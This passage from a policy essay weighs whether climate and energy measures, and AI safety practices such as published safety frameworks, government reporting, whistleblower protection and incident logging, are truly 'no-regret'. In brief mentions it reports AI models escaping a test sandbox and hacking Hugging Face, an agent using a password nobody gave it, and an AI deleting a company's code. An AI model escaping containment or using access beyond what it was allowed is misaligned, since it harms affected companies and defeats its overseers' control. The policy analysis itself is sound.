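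The 20% estimate is less precise than the table suggests. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4% to 36%, which includes the saving of a little over 30% that a household would have needed to break even at a 3% discount rate. Fowlie and colleagues also compared homes that had received the work with homes that had not, all belonging to people who had applied to the programme. They found savings of only 8% to 10%, with a much smaller margin of error, which makes the upper end of the first range hard to believe. The homes were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the second comparison could be biased, but it gives no sign that the experiment understated the savings.

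The most likely reason the savings fell short is that the software overestimated how much gas the homes burned before the work by more than 25%, and so overstated how much could be saved. Contractors also faced no penalty if the promised savings failed to appear. Their prices were no higher than in a comparable programme in Wisconsin. Households don't seem to have spent much of the savings on warmer rooms. Surveyors measured temperatures in several hundred homes on cold days and found only slight extra warmth, which the researchers estimated was worth less than $2 a year to each household.

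The social return depends heavily on the price of gas, which was very low in 2013, the year the researchers used. A higher price would improve the return. But a no-regret measure has to pay off even when gas is cheap, so insulation that pays off only when gas is expensive doesn't qualify.

### Do health, comfort or other programmes rescue the case?

Green Building Advisor's *Is weatherization cost effective* reports that after newspapers said efficiency upgrades don't pay, energy experts who knew the weatherization programme complained that the headline writers hadn't looked closely enough. One substantial reply is based on health benefits. A 2015 evaluation for the US Department of Energy valued the deaths prevented by a typical retrofit at nearly $5,000. If that figure were right, this benefit alone would exceed the full cost of the work and reverse the newspapers' conclusion.

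Fowlie and colleagues do not believe the $5,000 figure. The evaluators asked households whether anyone had needed medical attention because the home was too cold or too hot, then used a chain of assumptions to convert the answers into death rates. They did not test whether the result was statistically significant, and they left out the harm from radon and formaldehyde, two indoor pollutants whose levels rose after the work. These are good reasons to reject the figure, but they don't show that the true value is zero. A small average change in temperature could include a large one in a few dangerously cold homes, where one would expect most of any health benefit.

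Comfort is harder to dismiss, because the researchers put a value on warmer air but not on fewer draughts at the same temperature. Occupants of improved homes set their thermostats about half a degree Fahrenheit lower, perhaps because less draughty rooms felt warm enough. To close the gap between cost and savings at a 6% discount rate, comfort and health together would have to be worth about $220 a year to each household, nearly as much as the fuel saved. The low take-up suggests that most families did not expect benefits that large, although the paperwork was onerous enough to put off some who did.

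The most direct reply would be a similar programme that paid for itself, but the studies that Fowlie and colleagues cite also found disappointing savings. In Wisconsin, where customers were not selected for low incomes, measured gas savings were 29% of what was predicted, and the social return was again negative. Greenstone was also an author of that study, but other economists found disappointing savings from new appliances in Mexico and from building codes in California. Michigan should have been a favourable place to insulate, because it has cold winters and ageing houses.

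The conclusion also held when the paper was revised. The working paper (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram 2015) put predicted savings at 2.5 times actual savings and the social return at −9.5%. By 2018, the estimated ratio had risen to more than three, while the estimated return had improved somewhat.

All these results are averages over packages of work. Most of the Michigan homes received attic insulation and about a third received a new furnace, and some of those jobs probably paid for themselves. An owner with a bare attic and a high fuel bill may still have a no-regret measure available. But the general claim about insulation failed, and so did the software that was supposed to identify the homes where the work would pay off. The results also weaken the explanation that some obstacle keeps people from claiming free gains. If the gain is mostly a forecasting error, no obstacle is needed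 to explain why people didn't adopt the measure.

### When coping with today's weather raises tomorrow's risk

Adaptation planners assume instead that a town better able to handle today's floods and droughts will also be better able to handle a changed climate. If so, almost any worthwhile measure against present hazards is no-regret. Dilling, Daly and colleagues dispute this assumption in *The dynamics of vulnerability* (2015), arguing that such measures may be too weak for larger changes and can create new vulnerabilities as people respond to them and society changes.

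*Adaptation Policy* (Nature Climate Change, 2015) reports on a review of more than 150 works and retells one case from Ghana. Workers whose farming and fishing were at risk from the climate began making charcoal as a second source of income. This made them less dependent on a good harvest or catch, and would have looked worthwhile in any climate. But making charcoal degraded the forest, and over the longer term the communities ended up at greater risk.

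Flood defences that attract new building, like the sea wall, can fail in the same way. *Adaptation to flood risk* (Kreibich et al., 2017) reports that flood damage has risen in many regions mainly because more people and property are in flood-prone areas, and that climate change has had little visible effect on the damage so far. This doesn't prove that the defences drew people in, but a planner who assumes a fixed population is ignoring the main cause of the increase. Defences can also move the danger elsewhere. Legal Planet (2018), a blog on environmental law, describes towns along the Mississippi competing to build higher levees because the land behind the lower levee floods first.

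These cases show a weakness in the usual argument for no-regret measures, which assumes that D, the climate damage a measure prevents, is never negative. For the charcoal makers it was negative, because the new trade added to the damage. Under a strict definition, then, charcoal was never a no-regret measure. Dilling and colleagues used a common but looser definition, under which a policy qualifies if it is worthwhile without regard to climate change. A planner who applies that definition doesn't consider D, and so can miss that it is negative.

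Climate researchers call such outcomes maladaptation. Magnan, in *Avoiding maladaptation to climate change*, uses a definition written by sixteen experts in 2012, which covers anything that increases vulnerability to the climate or significantly undermines people's capacity to adapt, now or later. Magnan is more hopeful than Dilling and colleagues about starting with present problems, because much of the future risk on coasts comes from mistakes people are already making, such as building too close to the shore, and correcting them helps both now and later. The two positions are compatible, since Magnan counts a project as adaptation only if it reduces both present and future vulnerability. How often projects fail that test is unknown, because a review of published cases can show that such failures happen but not that they are typical.

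### Saving water in American cities

Urban water conservation can help a city through one drought but leave it more vulnerable later. In a 2013 presentation, *The Dynamics of Vulnerability and Implications for Climate Change Adaptation*, Dilling, Daly and colleagues traced what happens after a city responds to drought by reducing demand. The immediate problem shrinks, but the utility earns less because it sells less water. The city may also have little left to cut in the next drought because residents have already made the easy savings, a problem known as "demand hardening".

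Suppose, for example, that a city uses 100 units of water a year, 30 of them on lawns. When a drought cuts supply to 75, the city bans lawn watering, use falls to 70 and nobody goes short. Later the city pays residents to remove most of their grass, which cuts lawn use to 10 and total use to 80. If the city keeps the 20 units it has saved in the reservoir, it is safer than before. But if it lets developers build lawnless homes that use those 20 units, total use returns to 100. When the same drought recurs, a ban on lawn watering saves only 10 units, so the city needs 90 but has 75.

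So the outcome depends on who gets the saved water. Christopher Scott of the University of Arizona and colleagues reach the same conclusion about farming, according to Inkstain's *To what extent does water conservation reduce resilience* (2015). They argue that efficient irrigation undermines a river basin's resilience unless someone caps total use or the irrigated area.

Water conservation has nevertheless done well by its managers' standards. For *Drought in urban water systems*, Dilling, Daly and colleagues interviewed a water utility manager in each of 19 US cities with a history of drought. Fifteen pointed to lower water use as a sign of success. Several cities had got through a drought without compulsory restrictions, and one had dropped its plans for desalination plants. Conservation looks like a good low-regret measure because, if the rain returns, a city that paid for low-flow toilet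 rebates has spent little compared with one that built a desalination plant.

Melbourne instead built a desalination plant and a pipeline. Magnan cites a study by Barnett and O'Neill that treats both projects as examples of maladaptation, partly because large works commit money and institutions to a path that is hard to leave. Their warning signs also include higher greenhouse gas emissions, burdens on the people already most at risk, high cost compared with the alternatives, and a weaker incentive to adapt.

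The American result is less solid than the Michigan one. The managers were judging their own programmes, and some found it difficult to say how much of the saving was due to the programme, especially outdoors. Dilling and colleagues give no ratio of benefits to costs. Ten of the 19 managers also said that their drought measures limited flexibility, according to the 2013 presentation. The IPCC's *Decision-Making Options for Managing Risk* lists retrofitted infrastructure and stricter building codes among options with wide benefits, with high confidence in the first and medium confidence in the second. But confidence that a measure helps is not evidence that it is worth its price. The engineers in Michigan were right that insulation saves energy, but that did not show it was worth the money.

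### A rule that few writers questioned

In *Climate Adaptation Heuristics and the Science/Policy Divide*, Preston, Mustelin and Maloney examined whether writing on climate adaptation from 2003 to 2012 endorsed or criticised eight rules of thumb, including "adaptation is local", "adaptation is urgent" and "no regrets". They searched Google Scholar for phrases that a writer invoking each rule might use, then classified the passage around each phrase as endorsing the rule, criticising it or neither, using criteria set beforehand. For example, calling no-regret options a desirable place to start counted as endorsement, and saying that few options would satisfy every stakeholder counted as criticism.

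Of the 108 documents found on "no regrets", 71 endorsed the rule and three criticised it. Specialists were more critical of the claim that planned adaptation is better than reacting to events, with the documents that took a side split evenly.

The search probably exaggerates the consensus. Many of the search phrases, such as "pursue no regrets" and "no regrets … should be", were ones an advocate would write, and a critic might have used other words. Forty of the 108 documents came from searches for "win-win", which is a different idea. Someone who recommends no-regret measures as a first step may also know their limits. Even after a generous correction for these problems, critics would be a small minority. The endorsements also don't show whether the measures worked.

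Preston and colleagues' own main objections are that writers are vague about whose regret they mean and that the measures are usually too modest for the problem. They also warn of "single action bias", in which people who have taken one step against a danger lose interest in taking another. For example, a council that has repaired its drains may feel it has dealt with flooding. Preston and colleagues still encourage no-regret measures, but they want planners to name the follow-up measures in advance because of this risk. They do not measure how often an easy step displaces a harder one. Governments can also deliberately use easy steps to avoid harder ones, as the United States did in the climate talks.

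### Three checks for AI safety practices

Anyone who proposes a safety practice as no-regret can calculate what share of its expected benefits it needs to break even. In Michigan, the software predicted savings worth $9,810 from work that cost $4,585, so the work needed 47% of those savings to break even. At the same discount rate, it delivered about 30%. Suppose an incident log costs a developer $4 for every $5 it should save through faster repairs, even if severe AI risks turn out to be small. The developer needs 80% of the expected savings to break even. There is no reason to think the 30% figure applies to software companies, but a practice that needs 80% of its expected benefits should be called no-regret only if someone has measured its results.

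Implementation costs need a separate check because estimates tend to cover a measure but leave out the effort of getting people to use it, an omission the IPCC noted in 2001. Adding the $1,050 spent on recruiting each household raises the break-even share in Michigan from 47% to 57%. The higher figure still excludes the programme's overheads and the hours families spent collecting pay slips and deeds. A mature programme might spend less on recruitment, since Fowlie and colleagues were running such a campaign for the first time. For an AI developer, the equivalent costs would include lawyers' time to review a document before publication. A government that receives the document also has to pay someone to read it.

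The remaining check is whether an easy measure makes a larger one less likely. The earlier table of invented figures gave the log a benefit of 8 in the severe future and testing before release a benefit of 40. Assume that a developer can do both and that the benefits add up. If adopting the log reduces the chance of testing by q, the log's net contribution in that future is 8 − 40q, which is negative once q exceeds 20%. In the moderate future, where the benefits are 6 and 10, the net contribution is negative only if q exceeds 60%. If q is between 20% and 60%, the log therefore helps in the moderate future but does harm in the severe one. Nobody knows q for any AI practice, and it could be negative, since a reluctant board might agree to pay for testing after seeing a log full of near misses.

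## Published safety frameworks, government reports and whistleblower protection

A developer gives up much less by publishing its safety rules, reporting to a government office or letting its employees report concerns to one than by delaying a release or halting training. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a strategy for governments built around such practices, and claims that it would make AI safer while placing only negligible burdens on companies. That makes the strategy a good test of whether low-burden safety measures exist.

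### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock start from four premises. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or which rules would suit it. It would have military uses, so governments will inevitably oversee it to some degree. And governments need years to hire experts, write workable laws and set up secure ways to handle companies' secrets. Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should restrict little for now and prepare as much as they can.

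The first measures on their list concern information. Developers would publish their safety policies, give more sensitive details to a government agency in confidence, and later submit to audits. The law would protect employees who warned the agency of a danger. Governments would also share information with one another, fund bodies that test models, hire more technical staff, and set security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. They would write legal definitions that an agency can update quickly. The US Congress would not override state AI laws before agreeing on federal ones.

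Winter and Bullock call their proposals win-win but concede that they "would mostly be redundant" if AI progress levelled off. That makes the proposals low-regret at best by the stricter climate definitions. Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, doesn't try to persuade readers who are certain that such AI will not arrive in their lifetimes. A no-regret measure would have to be worthwhile even if those readers were right.

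Also, the costs are small only for the companies. Winter and Bullock would set almost no limit on the public money and political effort that governments put into preparing. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money for a measure is wasted, a 5% chance of some good effect on such an important invention would repay it a thousand times over.

Whether a measure is worth its cost depends on the size of its effect. Suppose it costs $5 million a year and has a 5% chance of working. To break even, it must prevent $100 million of expected harm a year if it does work. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the measure must cut its yearly probability by ten percentage points, which is a large reduction to expect from a reporting system. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, a cut of 0.01 percentage points is enough. The argument therefore depends on the first premise, which Winter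 and Bullock leave others to defend.

### Too much power, or too little

Libertarians object that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that they cannot rule this out, but reply that most of their measures collect information without forbidding anything, that elected politicians can supervise the agencies, and that an unprepared government is likely to regulate more clumsily in a crisis. They leave wider emergency powers off their list because of the danger of abuse. As an example of such abuse, they cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries against a domestic company.

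In the earlier table of invented figures, a long halt to training loses 30 units if the risk is small. Suppose that running a reporting system loses 1 unit, and that its only benefit in that case is better information, which makes a needless halt less likely. If it lowers the probability of a halt by more than about 3.3 percentage points, the system produces a net gain even though the risk is small, and it could qualify as no-regret. If the agency that receives the reports instead becomes an advocate for using its powers, a halt becomes more likely and the system loses more than 1 unit. Winter and Bullock give reasons to expect that reporting would make a needless halt less likely, but they don't measure the effect.

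Another objection is that letting an agency update legal definitions, though it keeps them current, takes decisions away from elected legislators. Winter and Bullock would limit what the agency can change and keep it answerable to Congress and the White House. Other critics would leave most oversight to private bodies. Winter and Bullock welcome such bodies, but point out that the main proposals for them still need a competent government office to license and supervise the private regulators.

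People who want strict rules object that the programme is too weak. Winter and Bullock answer that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should support the light measures in the meantime. This assumes that light measures do not make strong ones less likely, and recent state laws give some reason to doubt that. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law based on disclosure. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American, European and voluntary rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), bills in New York and Massachusetts then shifted quickly towards SB 53's final text, possibly because of a "lock-in effect". New York's RAISE Act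 lost its ban on releasing high-risk models.

Other events count against displacement. SB 1047 failed before SB 53 existed, so the milder law did not displace it. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires outside evaluation. A weak law can also give its supporters something to amend. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but they have called for a stronger SB 53 since the company's AI agents hacked another firm in the summer of 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

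### What the laws require, and of whom

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. They must review it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and may not make materially false statements about those risks or about their compliance. A developer must also publish a transparency report about each new model. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and any part outsiders played in them.

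Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, such as for coding or research. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public records law. A company that breaks the rules faces civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

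None of these measures specifies how safe a model has to be. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to say whether and how they manage risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

New York's RAISE Act requires a similar published framework. In Europe, the AI Act imposes broadly worded duties on providers of the most capable models, and a voluntary Code of Practice details how companies that sign it will meet them. Signatories write a safety and security framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it. These documents contain more than the American ones, and in some cases companies must send them to the regulator, the European AI Office.

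| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the AI Office |
| Yearly revenue | $500 million for the full duties | $500 million | Not part of the test |
| Risks | Mass-casualty weapons, serious crime and cyberattacks, loss of control | Same | Also large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights |
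| Whistleblowers | Protects some employees | No provision | Relies mainly on a separate EU law |

A tenfold difference in the computing threshold greatly changes how many models exceed it. CSIS cites Epoch AI, an outside research group, which estimated in May 2026 that three models exceeded 10²⁶ operations (two from xAI and one from OpenAI) and about fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected other major laboratories to cross the higher threshold soon.

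A high threshold limits the total cost because few companies have to comply, but it can leave out important models. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models fell below the threshold even though US government testers found them much easier to hijack than comparable American models. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) raised the same objection to a federal proposal and added that computing thresholds could burden open-source projects.

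Thresholds also go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months of the veto, DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology will report every year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions are still suitable, but legislators would have to pass any change. This need for new legislation is a mild form of the lock-in that Coastal Wiki's definition of no-regret rules out.

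### What compliance costs

Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* points out that much of SB 53 legally requires things that the major companies already claim to do. Developers can also put the transparency report inside a system card, the technical description that many of them already publish with a new model. For such a company, the law adds little work, and it adds little information because most of the material would have been public anyway. The main new constraint is that the company can no longer legally stop these practices.

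Legal exposure could cost more than writing the framework. Once a false statement about safety can bring a penalty, lawyers will want to check every sentence. A cautious lawyer may also advise the company to promise less, which would reduce the framework's benefit.

More evidence exists on how much work reporting to government takes, because the US Commerce Department had to estimate it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was a proposed rule that would have required companies training the largest models or running the largest computing clusters to report to the department every quarter on matters such as their safety test results and how they protect model weights. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total, for at most 15 companies.

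Trade groups thought the estimate of 5,000 hours was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce divided it by 15 companies, treated the result, 333 hours, as the most any company would need, and reported that its members expected to need more. But 333 hours is the average if all 15 companies report, and the average would be higher if fewer companies accounted for the same total. CCIA (2024), an association of technology companies, called quarterly reports too heavy a burden. It also warned that the department would have to review large amounts of material quickly, a cost to taxpayers that the 5,000 hours do not include.

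Winter and Bullock, by contrast, describe the burden as about five companies each sending "one email" every few months. This leaves out the work of preparing each report, which even the official estimate implies would take about 83 hours. A legal note, Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports*, adds that companies would have had to describe activities planned for the next six months and answer follow-up questions. A company that filed a single report would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing further to declare. According to Mayer Brown (2024), failure to comply could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison, so executives would have been unlikely to leave the report to a junior employee.

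The next table puts these claims on one scale, using an assumed staff cost of $200 an hour. It compares the result with yearly revenue of $500 million, the level at which SB 53's full duties begin.

| Assumption | Hours per company a year | Cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official total, 15 companies | 333 | $67,000 | 0.01% |
| Official total, 5 companies | 1,000 | $200,000 | 0.04% |
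| Ten times the official total, 5 companies | 10,000 | $2 million | 0.4% |

So the work takes more than "one email", but Winter and Bullock are right that the cost is small for companies of this size. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, it would be below half a percent of revenue. The estimate excludes harm from leaked secrets, which could be much larger, and any delay to a release while staff prepare a report.

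The dispute over the rule was also narrower than the language suggests. The Chamber asked for annual reports, and CCIA asked for annual or half-yearly reports with 60 days to answer questions. Winter and Bullock report that no AI company objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the content and frequency. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* for fuller reports and for disclosure of unforeseen model behaviour within a week. The department abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so nobody measured its actual cost.

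In an older estimate, from 2023, the non-profit The Future Society put the cost of complying with the EU's planned rules for general-purpose models at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in each model, or $70,000 to $1.34 million for a model that costs $100 million. The top of the range is 19 times the bottom, which shows how uncertain the cost was before the rules were final. The percentages are also a poor guide to other cases, because writing a framework costs roughly the same for a large model as for a small one and so takes a larger share of the investment in a cheaper model.

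SB 53 should by now have produced real figures to compare with these forecasts, but the public debate about it has mostly been about what it covers. CSIS compares nine sets of rules in detail but gives no measured cost for any of them. Economists in Michigan could check the predicted savings from insulation against energy bills, whereas the predicted costs and benefits of AI reporting are still unchecked.

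### What disclosure has produced so far

In July 2026, during SB 53's first year, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, which is a gap in the law's incident rules. The public knows about the attack mainly through Hugging Face, OpenAI and investigators OpenAI chose to admit. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also raised doubts about the law's routine duties, saying it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

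This is weak evidence that the law has failed, because the summaries of internal risk are confidential and the state may have learned things from them that outsiders cannot see. Still, the law was meant to produce information, so it is a poor result that a committee chair could not tell whether companies were obeying it.

One clear benefit of publishing safety frameworks is that outsiders can compare them. CSIS cites SaferAI, which rated the risk management of companies with published frameworks and gave the best company 34%. Oxford researchers compared several frameworks with the EU Code and found considerable agreement. Customers and legislators can use such comparisons.

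Publishing a safety framework also lets people notice when a company changes it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came near certain danger points. KQED says companies make such changes quietly. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company can still weaken its promises, so the benefit depends on whether customers, investors or lawmakers react.

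Voluntary promises lack even that safeguard. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on 29 September 2026 (date from Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points concern internal controls on models, outside audits and a board committee to review progress (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered. The commitment places little burden on the companies, but its benefit is doubtful because, according to the index, four of the six signatories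 or their subsidiaries had already weakened earlier promises.

### Is evidence worth paying for?

Supporters of disclosure laws also have an argument that does not depend on exposing wrongdoing. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that lawmakers who demand strong evidence before acting on AI may never get it, because companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to collect or share it. They conclude that regulation should first aim to produce that evidence.

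*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, applies similar reasoning to SB 53. Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies disclose how they manage risk and having public bodies check those disclosures. One of the report's contributors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third now works for the state office that receives reports under SB 53.

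Information has this kind of value only if it can change a decision. The invented table can illustrate this if we leave out the moderate future and the long halt. If a legislature puts the chance of a severe future at 10% and must choose now, the incident log gives the best average result, 1.7. If it could first learn which future was coming, it would choose the log when the risk was small and testing when it was severe, for an average of 4.9. Perfect information would be worth the difference, 3.2. Real reports would be worth less, because they are incomplete and companies write them.

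Sceptics can therefore accept the principle but doubt that it will work in practice. If a threshold misses an important model, the evidence will be incomplete, as Omaar feared. An agency may also lack the staff to understand the reports it receives. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this problem, arguing that states generally cannot process detailed reports securely and that the federal government should collect them. For now, California has given the task to its emergency services office, and Congress has passed no federal equivalent.

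Support for disclosure now extends well beyond safety campaigners. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Writers on climate adaptation endorsed "no regrets" measures almost as widely, but their agreement did not show that the measures worked.

On present evidence, publishing a safety framework is low-regret for a large developer and for society. It adds little burden for a company that already has a framework, and outsiders can compare the document with others and hold the company to it. Publishing is not clearly no-regret, because the frameworks deal with catastrophes and would have few uses if the risks turned out to be small. This judgment also assumes that the framework is specific enough to check, since a company could satisfy the letter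 of SB 53 with a vague document that took almost no effort and gave outsiders no useful information.

Routine reports to government are low-regret only if they come from a few large companies, at intervals those companies can manage, and go to an office with enough skilled staff to read them. Reporting every six months, with faster notice for urgent matters, seems like a reasonable compromise. If the office lacks skilled staff, the reports are a burden without any benefit to society, however AI develops. Whether they are also no-regret depends on whether they prevent needless regulation or encourage it, and nobody has shown which.

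### Protecting people who speak up

Companies decide what to include in their reports. Whistleblower protection forbids employers to punish staff who disclose a danger, which gives the government a way to learn what the reports leave out. The only new documents companies have to write are notices to staff, and most of the cost arises only when someone makes a disclosure.

Such warnings may already exist inside the companies. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack, and that the company ignored them. Legal protection could have let the staff take their concerns outside the company, though it would not have made managers listen.

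Winter and Bullock note that SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. SB 1047 would have also protected contractors and subcontractors. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from RAISE, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

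Other laws fill part of the gap. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of any law. From August 2026, European whistleblower rules also cover breaches of the AI Act. But a model can be dangerous even if nobody has broken a law. Winter and Bullock's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown software flaws. Releasing a model like it to the public without warning would probably have been legal and could have done great harm. An engineer outside the risk team who objected to such a release might have no protection under either SB 53 or California's general law.

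Federal law protects American rail workers who report a hazardous condition, even if the condition is legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced, would similarly protect AI workers who tell the government about "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security.

Winter and Bullock acknowledge two costs of whistleblower protection. Dismissed employees may bring baseless lawsuits, and a law that is too broad may help people leave with trade secrets. The second risk is smaller if the law protects disclosures to a secure government office but not to the press or rivals. A third, less visible cost may be that managers who fear disclosure share worrying test results with fewer colleagues, so fewer people can spot a problem. CSIS says safety researchers commonly accept that whistleblower protection is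 highly effective and low in cost, but it provides no measurements of either.

Research on corporate fraud offers some evidence on the effectiveness of whistleblowing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played an important part in exposing them, while those responsible for watching for fraud, such as auditors and the securities regulator, did less than one might expect. This supports the idea that staff know things formal reports leave out.

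The comparison with fraud is imperfect in two ways. Fraud is illegal and leaves financial records that an investigator can check, whereas two competent engineers may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that money helps explain why employees come forward, and neither SB 53 nor a ban on retaliation alone pays whistleblowers. An AI researcher who could lose valuable shares and a career in a small industry may stay silent even when protected from dismissal.

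Of the three practices, broad whistleblower protection is closest to no-regret for society. In a small-risk future it could still expose ordinary dangers, such as a leak of medical records or a faulty product, and it imposes little burden if nobody has anything to disclose. This depends on the law covering all staff and dangers well short of catastrophe, directing disclosures to an office that can keep secrets, and letting courts dismiss baseless claims quickly. California's version is low-regret. It imposes very little burden, but it would do almost no good in a small-risk future, and in a severe one it may not protect the employee who first saw the problem.

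## Incident logging and reporting

Employees can warn a government only about dangers they know of, and the earliest sign of a danger is often a small fault. For example, an AI agent might use a password that nobody gave it, and an engineer might stop it before it does any damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts such near misses as incidents, along with events that cause harm.

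There are three ways to record incidents, and they impose very different burdens. An internal log stays inside the company and mainly takes up engineers' time. With confidential reporting, companies or their staff also send accounts to a neutral body, which removes names, looks for patterns and warns others, but cannot punish anyone. With mandatory reporting, the law requires a company to report incidents by a deadline to a regulator or to an agency that can pass the report to one. Advocates of "incident reporting" sometimes cite the success of confidential reporting in aviation to support mandatory schemes, which work quite differently.

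### From a fault to a fix

For an incident log to be useful, someone has to notice a fault, recognise that it matters and write it down. Someone else has to read the entry, investigate and find the cause. A manager then has to pay for a repair, and the repair has to work. Almost all of the benefit comes from working repairs, so a log with thousands of entries and no repairs takes effort to maintain and provides almost no benefit.

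A log preserves evidence. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that the European Commission wants companies to keep track of warning signs beforehand because these are often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident.

Suppose a developer's engineers make 2,000 entries a year and spend half an hour on each, and investigations take another 1,000 hours. At the $200 an hour assumed earlier for government reports, the log costs $400,000 a year. It breaks even if it prevents two repeats a year of a fault that would occupy 25 engineers for a week each time. Ordinary faults can be at least that expensive. Wei and Heim's list of incidents includes an AI system accidentally deleting all of a company's code.

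Software companies commonly write up their outages without any law requiring it, which suggests that they expect it to be worth the effort. In material that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected, OpenAI describes formal incident plans with on-call staff, thresholds for alerting managers and a process for applying lessons. The institute found no information on a comparable framework at Google DeepMind, though the company may have an unpublished one.

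At least some developers already log serious faults. Near misses are easier to neglect, because an engineer who has stopped the problem gains little personally from spending another half hour describing it. This partly explains why a developer might not already log all incidents, even if doing so would be worthwhile overall.

### What pilots report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots through its internal system, but it had no way to warn TWA's.

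The United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976 to fill this gap. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an example of confidential reporting. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the regulator that can suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details, adds a selection of reports to a public database and issues alerts about hazards.

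Pilots also have a personal incentive to report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspension, even if it learns of the violation in another way. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. ASRS now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

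No one has a causal estimate of how many accidents ASRS has prevented. Flying became much safer after 1976, but airlines also acquired more reliable engines, better training and instruments that warn of nearby terrain and aircraft. The system opened to the whole country at once, which left no comparison group. Because the reports are voluntary, they cannot be used to measure how often a hazard occurs. The aviation record is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when it is safe to do so, but it is weaker evidence about the effects of those reports.

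Other aviation systems show how complete reporting can become. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. But a bird strike is easy to recognise and rarely anyone's fault, whereas an engineer who gave an AI agent too much access to a network has more reason not to report an incident.

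### What hospitals miss

Hospitals adopted incident reporting partly because of aviation's reputation. By the late 2010s, England's national system was receiving about two million reports a year, mostly about events that had caused little or no harm.

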